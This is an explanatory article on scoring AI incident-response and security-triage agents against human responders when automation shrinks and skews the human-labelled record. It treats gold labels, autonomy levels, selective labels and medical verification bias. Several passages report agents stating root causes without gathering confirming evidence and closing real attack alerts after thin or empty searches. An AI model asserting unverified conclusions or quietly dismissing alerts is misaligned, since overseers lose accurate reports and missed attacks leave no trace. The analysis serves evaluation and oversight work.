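# Evaluating AI agents against human decisions when deployment changes which outcomes are observed

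## How AI agents for incident response are scored against human responders

Incident response is the work of noticing, diagnosing and ending a failure or attack in a running computer system. At large internet companies, site reliability engineers do most of this work. Their chat messages, typed commands, notes and written reviews record how they handled each incident. Companies now hand part of the work to AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that can query monitoring data, form a hypothesis about a fault and, if permitted, change the live system. To decide how much to hand over, a company compares the agent with what human responders did in similar incidents. That comparison becomes harder as the agent takes on more of the work, because humans handle fewer incidents and the ones they still handle are less typical.

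### One incident from alert to review

*How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) follows a simulated outage at Google from start to finish. The engineer who is paged typically has five minutes to acknowledge the page, and is then under pressure to find a mitigation, an action that stops the incident's harm whether or not anyone knows the cause yet. Google keeps a closed list of standard mitigations, such as draining traffic away from a failing site, rolling back a release, restarting a program or adding capacity. Its engineers track the mean time to mitigation separately from the mean time to repair, which runs until the full fix.

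In this outage, an AI assistant in the engineer's terminal searches the monitoring data and logs and proposes a restart. The engineer reads and approves the plan, but the restart fails. The assistant then finds that the engineer's program is the only one failing in its cluster, which suggests that the fault is in the program or its configuration rather than the machines. The engineer points the assistant to the source code, and in under two minutes it traces the problem to a logic error in a recent configuration push. It drafts a change that reverts the push and adds a safeguard, and the service recovers as the change rolls out. The last step is the postmortem, a blameless written review with a timeline and a list of follow-up work.

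Anyone grading the assistant on this outage would need to know the state of the system when the assistant acted, as well as the final fix. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas note that rolling back a program is generally safe, but not while the service is receiving a configuration push. A grader also needs to know what a competent person would have checked, and in what order. Google's engineers call this a human trajectory, meaning the ordered record of what a human responder looked at, concluded and did during an incident. The record of the outage above shows a human working with an agent. An evaluator may want to compare that arrangement with a human alone or an agent alone, so the three have to be distinguishable in the logs.

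### How Google builds and uses its test data

The record of an on-call responder's trajectory is usually scattered across chats, incident notes and command histories. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a Google tool called IRM-Analyzer that reconstructs trajectories from these sources. It uses language processing to identify the responder's actions (such as draining a cluster or restarting a task), the tools they used and the hypotheses they considered, and puts them in time order. Agents learn from the reconstructed trajectories and are also tested with them.

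Google sorts the test data into bronze, silver and gold by how far it can trust the labels. Automatic rules label the bronze data. Programs also label the silver data, but Google calibrates these labels against expert-checked ones and requires a minimum quality. The gold set contains incidents whose correct response human experts have confirmed, and an evaluator scores the agent against it.

The grades matter because a wrong label distorts the score in either direction. Suppose an agent proposes a mitigation in 100 incidents and 80 of its proposals match the bronze labels. Its observed precision, the share of its proposals that count as correct, is 80%. Experts then review the incidents and find that the agent and the label were both wrong in 5 of the 80 matches, and that the agent was right and the label wrong in 10 of the 20 mismatches. The true precision is therefore 85%. With other label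 errors it could just as easily have been below 80%, and only expert review can reveal which. Google cannot have experts check every incident, so it uses stratified sampling, dividing incidents into groups and drawing some from each for manual review to keep the reviewed set diverse. The resulting gold labels show how far to trust the silver ones. Responders also supply gold labels when they declare an incident mitigated, by accepting or correcting a suggested description of what they did.

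Every night Google runs its agents on a rolling set of recent real incidents and scores them in two ways. A second language model grades the investigation, including the agent's intermediate reasoning, the route it took and the tools it called. A fixed program then compares the agent's final mitigation with the gold answer and accepts only an exact match, including which program and version it names, so an agent that proposes only to "roll back" gets no credit.

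Scoring an agent's investigation as well as its answer matters because an agent can name the right cause without confirming it. Lyu (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, tested eleven language models on 754 reproducible faults in two microservice applications. The best model reached a joint accuracy of 0.78 on one application and 0.68 on the other. But in 33.1% and 29.4% of cases respectively, GPT-5, a 2025 model, named the correct root cause without gathering the evidence to confirm it. These were replayed faults in small applications, so the rates may not carry over to Google's systems or to newer models. Still, scoring only final answers gives the same mark to an agent that guesses well on familiar faults as to one that diagnoses them, and the difference may show only when an unfamiliar fault arrives.

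### Autonomy levels and AI Operator

Agents that score well get more freedom to act. Papapanagiotou and colleagues define five levels of autonomy according to which parts of the work software does and which parts a person still does.

| Level | Monitoring | Investigation | Approving the mitigation | Carrying it out | Directing a multi-step response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Software | Human | Human | Human | Human |
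| L1, assisted | Software | Software | Human | Human | Human |
| L2, partial | Software | Software | Human | Software | Human |
| L3, high | Software | Software | Software | Software | Human |
| L4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

Moving from L0 to L1 takes little more than useful tools that engineers adopt. To reach L2, an agent must reliably propose correct actions and have a safe way to execute them. The step from L2 to L3 is the critical one because people no longer review changes before they reach the live system. Google requires high precision for this step, in proportion to the risk, and grants L3 only for well-defined scenarios. An L4 agent would plan and run a sequence of actions, watch the results, and try something else if an action failed.

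AI Operator, Google's most autonomous responder in the white paper, takes production alerts before any human does. It runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how human experts investigated similar incidents, and chooses a mitigation. It works at L2 for critical operations, where an engineer must accept the proposal, and at L3 for minor incidents, where it acts alone. After acting, it waits for a set period. The case ends if the alert clears; otherwise, the agent investigates again. If it cannot find the cause, or the situation is outside its safe boundaries, it passes the incident to a human with its full investigation history. A separate control layer checks every action before execution and can downgrade a request from L3 to L2 if the risk score is high or the system is in an unusual state.

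Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents and that Google compares its actions with the gold responses. They do not report its precision or the share of incidents it closed alone. In *AI in SRE*, a shorter and similarly general companion post, Malesevic and Heiser state that agents mitigate some issues autonomously, and they list continuous evaluation against a quality framework among Google's principles for adopting agents.

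### How much work agents have taken over

When Microsoft put its Azure SRE Agent on general sale in March 2026, it reported that it had deployed more than 1,300 agents across its own services and that more than 35,000 incidents had been "mitigated". Less than a month later, AbdulAziz (2026), in *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows*, gave the same figure of 35,000 for incidents "handled autonomously" over nine months. The Japanese technology blog FORSMILE, in *Microsoftの運用AI「Azure SRE Agent」* (2026), noted the change in wording and pointed out that Microsoft never defined "handled autonomously". The phrase might mean that the agent resolved the incident without help, or that it investigated on its own and left a proposal for an engineer.

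Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) reports that by August the agent had spread to over 3,000 internal services and processed more than 1.5 million incidents, with "up to 50%" resolved without human intervention. These figures need careful reading because Microsoft sells the product. The agent may have only investigated some of the incidents it "processed", so the difference between 35,000 and 1.5 million doesn't measure growth. "Up to 50%" is the top of a range, perhaps from the best service or the best month, and the average could be much lower.

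Even a much lower share would leave many incidents with no human trajectory, and vendors are moving further in the same direction. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reports on a product launched in December 2026 in which an agent acts as incident commander and calls in people when it needs their judgement.

### Potential outcomes, routing and overlap

Statisticians have a notation for the outcomes that are not observed when an agent handles an incident. Let x stand for the features of the incident that the organization recorded before anyone acted: the service, the type of alert, its severity, recent changes and the time of day. Let a stand for an action, and Y(a) for the outcome that would follow from that action, measured for example in minutes until mitigation. Every incident has one such value for each possible action, such as Y(restart) and Y(rollback),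 and these values are called its potential outcomes. The letter a can also stand for a way of handling the incident, which gives Y(human alone), Y(human with agent) and Y(agent alone).

Only one of these values can ever be observed. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference." The effect of one treatment relative to another on a given unit is the difference between two outcomes, and nobody can observe both. Trying both actions in sequence, as the engineer did in the simulated Google outage, doesn't solve the problem. The engineer reverted the configuration only after a failed restart and some minutes of further damage, so we don't know how long the outage would have lasted if the engineer had reverted it first.

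Holland describes two ways around the problem, and evaluators of agents use both, often without saying so. An evaluator can assume that two units are so alike that the outcome of one stands in for the missing outcome of the other. Scoring an agent against what a human did in a "similar" past incident rests on this assumption, which the data cannot fully test. The alternative is to give up on the single incident and estimate an average over many:

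average effect = E[Y(agent alone)] − E[Y(human alone)]

Here E is the average over all incidents in question. Incidents that went to the agent give information about the first term, and incidents that went to humans give information about the second. The estimate is good only if the two groups are comparable, which depends on how the organization divided them.

A routing rule determines whether an incident goes to the agent, to a human, or to both. Google's rule combines the criticality of the operation, the risk score at that moment and the agent's own decision to escalate. With Azure SRE Agent, the customer's administrators mark each action as allowed, blocked or requiring approval, as Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent* explained in November 2026. In its illustrative outage, two agents trace a slow checkout page to a configuration change, but the rollback doesn't proceed until an engineer approves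 it.

From the routing rule comes the propensity, which Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, defined for two treatments as the probability of receiving one of them given the observed features. For any number of actions it reads

e(a | x) = the probability that an incident with features x received action a

A fair comparison requires overlap, meaning that for every kind of incident x, each action being compared must have had some chance of being chosen, so e(a | x) is above 0 for all of them. Overlap fails if an organization sends all minor incidents to the agent and all critical ones to humans, because every propensity is then 0 or 1. Collecting more data under that policy doesn't help, since even a million minor incidents that the agent closed alone contain no information about how well humans would have handled them.

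Rosenbaum and Rubin add two further conditions. First, the recorded features must include everything that influenced both the routing and the outcome. If engineers keep alerts that look serious away from the agent and the log doesn't show why, incidents with identical x are not alike. A randomized trial avoids this problem because chance makes the assignment and the propensities are known. Google ran such a trial for a tool that suggests hypotheses to its on-call engineers. Second, one unit's outcome must not depend on another unit's treatment. This can fail when units compete for resources, and incidents compete mainly for the attention of a few engineers. An agent that clears the routine pages leaves those engineers more time for other incidents, which changes Y(human alone).

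The most striking figure in Microsoft's account comes from one product group, Azure App Service. AbdulAziz writes that the group cut its time to mitigation to 3 minutes, from an average of 40.5 hours "with human-only activity", a factor of 810. He does not establish that the two figures describe the same kinds of incident, or even the same kind of average. If quick jobs went to the agent and long, obscure failures stayed with people, a gap like this could appear even if the agent was no faster than a human on any single incident. The agent probably did save time, perhaps a lot of it, but these two figures cannot show how much.

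### Promotion and the supply of human-verified data

Google promotes an agent to L3 or L4 only after it shows "sustained, statistically significant success rates" against human-verified gold data, Papapanagiotou and colleagues write, but promotion makes such data scarce. If an agent succeeds in 95% of 400 gold incidents, the 95% margin of error is about 2 percentage points. With 40 incidents, the margin is nearly 7 points, too wide to separate a very good agent from a mediocre one. At L2, an engineer considers every proposal, which produces new labels. At L3, no engineer accepts or corrects the agent's proposals, so labels become scarce first for the routine incidents it has just been promoted to handle alone. These are also the incidents Google most wants to automate, so that its engineers can work on novel ones.

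Deployment also changes the written record of incidents. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas look forward to feeding each postmortem back to the model as training data, but an agent that drafts the postmortems for incidents it handled will eventually be learning largely from its own output. Researchers on performative prediction study the general case, in which deploying a model changes the data later used to train and evaluate it.

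Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google consider it counterproductive to preserve manual intervention skills artificially, and expect engineers to move on to designing guardrails and curating gold data. The labels would then come from reviewers, who can study an incident afterward even if no human responded to it. How well this works depends on whether people who seldom respond to incidents can still recognize the right response, and on how much of their time a company will pay for. Reviewers can establish that the agent chose the right mitigation, but they cannot observe Y(human alone), which a responder's record provided, because no human took the page.

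## Checking how deployment shrinks and shifts the human record

After a company hands some incidents to an agent, it usually keeps scoring the agent against the incidents humans still handle. Those incidents are no longer typical, so the score can move by ten points or more in either direction even though the agent hasn't changed. Before interpreting a score, an evaluator needs to list what the company does and doesn't record about each incident.

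### What each routing path records

The inventory has one row for each path an incident can take. The first three rows below follow the paths that Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe at Google, and the fourth covers incidents that never reach an agent.

| Path | Human action | Agent action | Outcome | Expert label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acts alone | None | Full trace | Of the agent's mitigation | None, unless someone reviews the incident later |
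| Agent proposes, engineer approves | Acceptance or refusal, perhaps with comments | Full trace | Of the mitigation the engineer allowed | Usually |
| Agent investigates, then escalates | Full trajectory | Investigation, often with no final proposal | Of the human's mitigation | Usually |
| Human only | Full trajectory | None | Of the human's mitigation | Usually |

Only the last row describes a human working alone. An engineer who takes over an escalated incident starts from the agent's notes. On the approval path, reading the agent's proposal may also bias the engineer's label toward it.

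An evaluator can recover some of the missing answers afterward. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) studies systems in which a model answers some cases and defers the rest to a person. If running the model costs nothing and has no side effects, the evaluator can also get its answers for the deferred cases, score the human and the model on each as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and take the difference. If nobody can run the model on the deferred cases, no case has both answers. Either way, the cases the model kept have no human answer, because a person can't be rerun on them afterward.

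Rerunning an incident agent requires the data it would have seen at the time. Barton explains in *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents* that the monitoring company Datadog keeps telemetry for a limited period, and that nobody can reconstruct it after it expires. The inventory should therefore include an expiry date for each kind of record. A rerun also produces only a proposal, which can be marked right or wrong but doesn't show how long the outage would have lasted if the agent had acted.

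The log should also state why each incident went to an agent or a human. Google's engineers have a "Red Button" that revokes the agents' permission to act alone during a catastrophic outage. While that permission is revoked, routine incidents return to the human record, but they come from a system that is already failing.

### A month of 1,000 incidents

Suppose a company has 1,000 incidents a month, of which 700 are routine and 300 novel. Experts label the correct response to every incident that a human handles, and they make no errors. The agent's proposals are correct for 95% of routine incidents and 60% of novel ones. At first, humans handle every incident and the agent only makes proposals. Then the agent starts handling 560 routine and 30 novel incidents a month itself.

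| | Routine (agent right) | Novel (agent right) | Total (agent right) | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 700 (665) | 300 (180) | 1,000 (845) | 84.5% |
| Taken over by the agent | 560 (532) | 30 (18) | 590 (550) | 93.2% |
| Left to humans | 140 (133) | 270 (162) | 410 (295) | 72.0% |

The 410 incidents in the bottom row form the new gold set. The agent scores 72.0% on it, down from 84.5%. A manager who saw only that drop might withdraw the agent even though it is working as well as ever. The new gold set also understates real declines in performance. If the agent's success rate on routine incidents dropped from 95% to 85%, it would get 70 more incidents wrong each month, and its overall success rate would fall by 7 points. Its gold-set score would fall by only 3.4 points, because few routine incidents are left in the set.

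Deployment leaves fewer labels, which widens the margin of error on the agent's routine score from about 1.6 points to 3.6. Collecting the smaller gold set for five months brings the number of routine labels back to 700 and restores the original margin. But the share of routine incidents has also fallen, from 70% of the old gold set to 34% of the new one, and collecting for longer doesn't change that. In this example, an evaluator who knows the original mix can recover the correct overall score by weighting the agent's scores on routine and other incidents by their original shares, since 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 60% = 84.5%.

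*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) notes that automation can leave people with the harder cases and without the routine practice that prepares them for those cases. Humans get the harder cases in this example too, but a company might instead let the agent search for the cause of obscure failures while its engineers keep the simple ones that have a written procedure. If the 410 incidents left to humans were 380 routine and 30 novel, the same agent would be right on 379 of them and score 92.4%.

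Labeling can inflate an agent's score even if routing doesn't, because failures with clear causes and tidy records are easier to turn into test cases. Datadog had a similar problem, though it came from selecting evidence within each incident rather than from selecting incidents. Its early test cases preserved only the telemetry directly tied to the root cause, and Barton reports that the agent looked more accurate on them than it was in real investigations. The company discarded many of the cases and rebuilt them with unrelated services and background errors. The pass rate fell by roughly 11% and the number of labels by 35%.

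### Selection on things nobody recorded

Weighting worked in the example because the 140 routine incidents left to humans were just like the 560 that the agent took. Real routing seldom produces such similar groups. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when an earlier decision determined which cases have observed outcomes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of bail: if a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have turned up in court. The judge may also have noticed something that was not recorded. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) and *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) both address this complication.

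In incident response, the agent may itself select which incidents go to humans, because it escalates when it is unsure. Suppose it is more likely to be wrong when it is unsure. It gets 35 of the 700 routine incidents wrong, and 28 of those 35 are among the 140 it passes to humans, so its score on that group is 80% instead of 95%. It gets 27 of the 30 novel incidents it keeps right, but only 153 of the 270 it passes on, or 57%. Its overall success rate is still 84.5%, but its gold-set score is now 64.6%. Weighting back to the original mix of routine and novel incidents raises the score only to 73.0%. The remaining gap of 11.5 points arises because, within each category, the agent passes on the incidents it is more likely to get wrong, and weighting by category doesn't correct for that.

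How well founded such doubts are depends heavily on the model. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) describe an agent that estimates its chance of being right and escalates if the estimate is below a threshold. The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to act wrongly than to escalate. If acting wrongly is four times as bad, the best threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. They gave eight language models decisions that people had already made, on matters such as loan applications and hotel bookings, and inferred each model's threshold from its behavior. GPT-5-mini's was 53% and GPT-5-nano's was 91%. The models also overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition.

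These were yes-or-no choices, and several of the models were small, so the figures may not apply to an incident agent. But replacing the agent's underlying model probably still changes which incidents reach humans, even if nobody edits the routing rule. Scoring the old and new models on the same stored incidents doesn't fully solve this, because the old model's uncertainty partly determined which incidents were stored. They include unusually many that are hard for the old model, which gives the new model an advantage.

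Google requires its agents to log their confidence along with their reasoning, so an evaluator there can at least compare incidents on which the agent was equally sure. When an engineer keeps an alert away from the agent because of a remark in a chat, no confidence is logged.

### Security alerts that software closes

The human record can shrink much further in a security operations center, the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks. Detection software can raise tens of thousands of alerts a day, and a first-tier analyst closes each one or escalates it for deeper investigation. In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) collected several thousand of these investigations from working centers. Each record is in effect a human trajectory, with the raw telemetry, the analyst's actions and queries, the intermediate reasoning and the final verdict.

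When software closes security alerts, analysts stop recording decisions about them. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) describes one such system, AACT, which learns from analysts' past decisions and automatically dismisses clearly benign alerts. Once it is running, analysts make new decisions only about the alerts it lets through. If the software escalates a harmless alert, an analyst looks at it and records the mistake, but if it closes an alert from a real attack, probably nobody looks again and the miss leaves no label.

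In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) could count the attack alerts that agents wrongly closed because they used a recorded attack whose events earlier researchers had annotated. They replayed four days of telemetry through a working alert system and gave 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of them attack-related, to agents of five common designs. The best of the five closed 91 of the attack alerts (40.4%), and the worst closed 158 (70.2%). A sixth design, which required stronger evidence before closing an alert, closed only 7. A live security operations center that labels only escalated alerts would record none of these misses.

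Four of the five common designs also retrieved fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one, and they often treated an empty search as a reason to close. A later reviewer would therefore have little evidence to examine. The miss rates may not be typical, since 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two web-server rules that fired during the attackers' reconnaissance. A center that closes one such alert may still catch the intruder through the next one.

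Checking closed alerts at random is of limited use because attacks are so rare. In their survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) cite one center where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At that rate, a center with 10,000 alerts a day would see one attack alert a day, or 365 a year. Ndichu and colleagues give 2% as a typical upper limit on the share of attacks a production filter may suppress. A filter at that limit would close about seven attack alerts a year, among more than 3.6 million others. A reviewer who opened 1,000 closed alerts at random would almost certainly find none of the seven. Only nine of the survey's 87 core studies used real alert data or an operating center, so there is little evidence of what filters miss in practice.

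Overall accuracy cannot replace those missing labels. The Hacker News (2026) published figures from the vendor Intezer, whose software triaged 25 million alerts, sent fewer than 2% to a human analyst, and reached "98% verdict accuracy". If attacks were as rare among those alerts as in the center that Ndichu and colleagues cite, a program that closed every alert unread would be 99.99% accurate.

Sending every alert back to analysts wouldn't produce a complete record either. A survey for the vendor Crogl, reported by CIO Dive, found that companies receive an average of 4,330 alerts a day and detect and investigate 37% of them. *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (Expert Insights, 2026) reports a survey by another vendor, Prophet Security, in which 28% of alerts went uninvestigated. Both vendors sell AI for this work and their figures differ widely, but both surveys suggest that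 people weren't investigating every alert. In the Prophet survey, 60% of respondents said that an uninvestigated alert had later become a material incident. Some missed attacks therefore do get a label, but only late and only if they caused visible harm.

### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers have studied the same problem, which they call verification bias, since at least the 1970s. It arises when doctors make a definitive diagnosis only for the patients they choose to examine further, and researchers then use those patients to judge a cheaper test.

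*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) examines selective labels in the diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction of blood flow to the heart. Some forms leave clear marks on an electrocardiogram (ECG), while others can occur with a normal one. Confirming the disease requires catheterization, an invasive examination of the arteries. The researchers took 2,437 visits to one hospital's emergency department that were followed by catheterization within ten days, and 65,854 that were followed by neither that nor a stress test. They trained three ECG models on the catheterized group to predict who would receive a stent or bypass. The untested patients had no diagnosis to check against, so the researchers looked at who suffered a major cardiovascular event within 30 days.

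AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. The three models had AUROCs between 0.740 and 0.770 among catheterized patients, but between 0.381 and 0.478 among untested patients. In the untested group, patients the models rated as higher risk tended to have fewer events.

The explanation lies in why doctors order the examination. A patient with an alarming ECG gets one anyway, but a patient with a normal ECG gets one only if something else is worrying, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Call disease that doesn't show on the ECG "hidden". Let a(x) be the probability that doctors test a patient who has ECG x and hidden disease, and b(x) the same probability for a patient with that ECG and no hidden disease. By Bayes' rule,

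odds of hidden disease among tested patients = odds among all patients × a(x) / b(x)

In Schubert and colleagues' simulation, a(x) is 0.815 and b(x) is 0.135 for the most normal-looking ECG. Compared with all patients who have that ECG, the odds of hidden disease are therefore six times as high among those tested and about a fifth as high among those untested. For the most abnormal ECG, both probabilities are 0.9, so the odds are the same in both groups. A model trained on tested patients learns to associate a normal ECG with higher risk, which is correct for those patients but wrong for everyone else.

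In the simulation, weighting the tested patients to resemble the untested ones on their ECGs left the AUROC unchanged at 0.378. Weighting by the true probability of testing, which depended on the clinical signal that the model wasn't given, raised it to 0.638, but that probability is unknown in the real data.

The hospital figures compare a procedure in one group with a cardiovascular event in the other, so the change of outcome may explain some of the drop, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Schubert and colleagues trained models on forms of heart attack, using a separate set of patients in Chongqing, and these models scored between 0.680 and 0.709 for the same events in the same untested group. A model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.310.

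An incident archive can mislead in the same way. Suppose engineers let the agent handle mild latency alerts unless a large customer calls to complain. If nobody logs the calls, the mild alerts in the human record will come from unusually serious incidents. An agent trained on that record could learn to treat all mild alerts as emergencies, and it would score well for doing so if the test incidents came from the same record.

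### Warning signs to track

A team can check whether the human record is shrinking by tracking the number of new gold labels for each incident type, the share of types with no human-handled case, and the age of the newest label in each type. The list of types has to stay fixed, because splitting types more finely leaves more of them empty. Datadog sorts its test cases by technology, problem, monitor type and difficulty, and those categories would be a reasonable starting point.

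Suppose the 700 routine incidents in the worked example fall into 70 types, with ten incidents of each type per month. The agent could take over its 560 by handling eight of every ten incidents in each type, or every incident in 56 types. If its accuracy is the same across types, the gold-set score is 72.0% either way, but the warning signs six months after the takeover differ greatly.

| Routine incidents | Agent takes 8 in 10 of every type | Agent takes 56 types entirely |
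|---|---|---|
| New gold labels per type each month | 2 in all 70 types | 10 in 14 types, none in 56 |
| Types with no human-handled case since the takeover | 0% | 80% |
| Age of the newest label | Under a month | Under a month in 14 types, six months in 56 |

When the agent handles every incident of certain types, overlap fails for 56 of those types, and an average over the remaining labels does not show this. A rolling test set like Google's makes the gap easier to miss, because a type drops out once its last labeled incident is too old to include. The evaluator should keep such a type in the results and mark it as unmeasured.

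A company can set alerts on these numbers. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a deployed system in which people and an automated judge independently label a sample of live conversations. The results are used to update the gold sets, and a drop in label quality triggers an investigation of both the human raters and the judge. An incident team could similarly start an investigation when an incident type goes a set number of weeks without a new label.

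Even when humans still handle some cases of every type, at two labels a month it would take about three years to collect the roughly 73 labels needed to measure one type's success rate of about 95% to within 5 points. By then, engineers would probably have rebuilt the system that the oldest labels describe.

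## Deciding what counts as a correct response

The worked example so far has assumed experts who always know the correct response. Before experts can label anything, an evaluator has to decide what "correct" means, and the same agent can look good under one definition and poor under another. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) separate the target, which people care about but cannot observe directly, from the proxy, which is whatever the data happen to record. In incident response, the target is roughly that harm to users ended quickly and without undue risk. Nobody has recorded the target, so data alone cannot show how closely a proxy follows it, and the evaluator has to assume a relationship between the two and defend it.

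Most companies can choose among five proxies.

| Yardstick | What counts as correct | What it wrongly rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the responder | Proposing what the human did | Copying human mistakes |
| Expert-confirmed mitigation | Proposing the action that experts confirmed | Choosing the recorded fix over another that works as well |
| Root cause | Naming the fault | Lucky guesses, and long diagnosis while users wait |
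| Time to mitigation | Ending the harm sooner | Easy incidents and hasty actions |
| Harm to users | Fewer failed requests or affected users | Good luck, such as an outage at a quiet hour |

The definition of a correct response also determines which kinds of missing data matter. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish outcomes that a decision can change from those it cannot. The root cause of an outage is the same whoever responds, so the main danger is that someone records it wrongly, or doesn't record it at all if the agent handled the incident. Time to mitigation and harm to users depend on the response, so an evaluator who uses them must also account for unobserved potential outcomes and unrecorded reasons for routing.

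### Agreement with the responder

Suppose human responders choose the right mitigation in 79.5% of the company's 1,000 monthly incidents, and the agent does so in 84.5%. Each incident has two possible mitigations, one right and one wrong, and the agent's errors are independent of the humans'.

| | Agent right | Agent wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 672 | 123 | 795 |
| Human wrong | 173 | 32 | 205 |
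| Total | 845 | 155 | 1,000 |

The agent and the humans agree on 704 incidents, or 70.4%, and in 32 of those both are wrong. An agent that copied every human decision would always agree with the humans but be right on only 79.5% of incidents. An agent that never made a mistake would agree with them on 79.5%. A company that promoted whichever agent agreed most with its engineers would therefore choose the copy over the other two agents, which are both right more often.

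Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment, the Oracle Test, to expose this kind of problem. The evaluator imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what concerns remain. In this example, that model is the copy, which still makes 205 mistakes a month.

If the errors really were independent, an evaluator who knew how often humans were right could work back from agreement to accuracy. With h for the humans' accuracy and p for the agent's,

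agreement = p × h + (1 − p) × (1 − h)

Solving for p converts an agreement of 70.4% into an accuracy of about 84.5%. But hard incidents tend to be hard for everyone, and an agent that learned from human trajectories may have learned the mistakes in them. If all 155 of the agent's errors fell on incidents that the humans also got wrong, agreement would be 95%. If none did, it would be 64%. The agent's accuracy is the same in both cases, so agreement can change even when the agent's quality does not.

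### Incidents with several right answers

Experts who build a gold set can correct the responders' mistakes, but if the set has only one answer per incident, Google's exact-match rule marks other effective responses as wrong. For example, if a bad release is failing in one cluster, an engineer might stop the harm by rolling the release back or by draining traffic to healthy clusters, but only one of these can match the gold answer.

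Suppose 200 of the 1,000 incidents have two valid mitigations. The gold answer is the one the responder used, if it was valid, and the agent's correct proposals are split evenly between the two. Exact matching then marks about 85 correct proposals as wrong, and the agent's score falls from 84.5% to 76%. The responders' score stays at 79.5% because their own choices set the gold answers, so they now appear to outperform the agent.

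In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) found that agents often gave correct answers that a benchmark would mark wrong because the wording didn't match its label. In their own benchmark of 90 simulated failures, the agent works on a running system. A program then accepts any fix that removes the fault and leaves the system healthy, using measures such as the share of user requests that succeed.

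An evaluator can't run that test on a past incident without rebuilding the system, but can instead ask experts to list every acceptable mitigation as precisely as Google's rule requires. The experts can also list actions that would have made the incident worse, because a harmful proposal should lower an agent's score more than a useless one.

### Alerts that clear by themselves

Some alerts need no mitigation. Clark and colleagues add such disturbances to their benchmark as noise, such as a crashed program that the cluster restarts automatically. If a responder acts during one of these disturbances, the alert clears and the log records a successful mitigation. Google's AI Operator closes a case when the alert clears after its action, so its record can contain the same error. If 30% of alerts would clear within the waiting period anyway, an agent whose actions did nothing would still close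 30% of its cases. An agent that fixed half of the real failures would close 65%.

The gold set should therefore include "wait" as a possible answer. For each alert type, the share of alerts that cleared before anyone acknowledged the page gives a rough idea of how often that type clears without intervention. But waiting needs evidence too, because some failures continue after their trigger is gone. In one SREGym scenario, requests time out after 50 milliseconds and the system retries them up to 30 times. A brief slowdown causes so many retries that they keep the system overloaded after the slowdown ends.

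### Grading a root cause

Evaluators sometimes grade an agent's explanation by how many words it shares with a written reference. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) explains that this works badly because descriptions of root causes often have the form "A due to B", where A is the symptom and B is the fault. A model can copy A from the incident summary, get B wrong, and still score well. In one case, a model blamed failing file uploads on a generic "backend service, API, or database" problem, but the cause was a configuration change in a load balancer.

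Clark and colleagues have a language model grade each diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault began, what exactly was wrong and how far the damage spread. The pass mark is 7/9, so a diagnosis fails if it misses one of these topics entirely. A human expert agreed with the grader on 95 of the 100 verdicts they checked. Two other models agreed with each other on 97 but with the expert on only 85 and 88. If the expert was right, the two models made mostly the same mistakes, and an evaluator who looked only at their agreement would have trusted them too much.

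Better reference answers take a lot of work to produce. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), a study of faults in the software of autonomous heavy vehicles, used only 12 past incidents because someone had to study each fix by hand. An agent that names the correct cause may still have guessed, as Lyu's results showed. *DataTrace* (2026) therefore also grades whether an agent inspected the evidence behind its answer.

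### Time to mitigation and harm to users

An agent can diagnose a fault correctly without helping users. In another SREGym scenario, one fault stops a monitoring service, which no user notices, and a second breaks a service that user requests depend on. An agent that deals only with the monitoring service has found one of the two faults, but the service users depend on is still broken.

Time to mitigation comes closer to what users experience, but averages of it are unreliable. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič used simulation and statistical analysis to show that mean time to recovery and mean time to mitigation are "poorly suited" to making decisions or following trends. Duration also doesn't capture an incident's difficulty. According to slides from a 2022 USENIX conference, two incidents of equal length can differ greatly in the surprise and uncertainty they involve. Google still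 uses the measure for its own tools. Papapanagiotou and colleagues credit AI-generated investigation dashboards with reducing mean time to mitigation by roughly 44% "for supported incidents", which may be easier than the rest.

Harm to users is the closest of the five proxies to the target. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) presents a benchmark for measuring it, in which an agent maintains a live application under continuous traffic, so failures and repairs change the service users receive. In production, the measure depends partly on luck. The same mistake causes fewer failed requests at three in the morning than at noon, and a reckless action that happens to work scores as well as a careful one.

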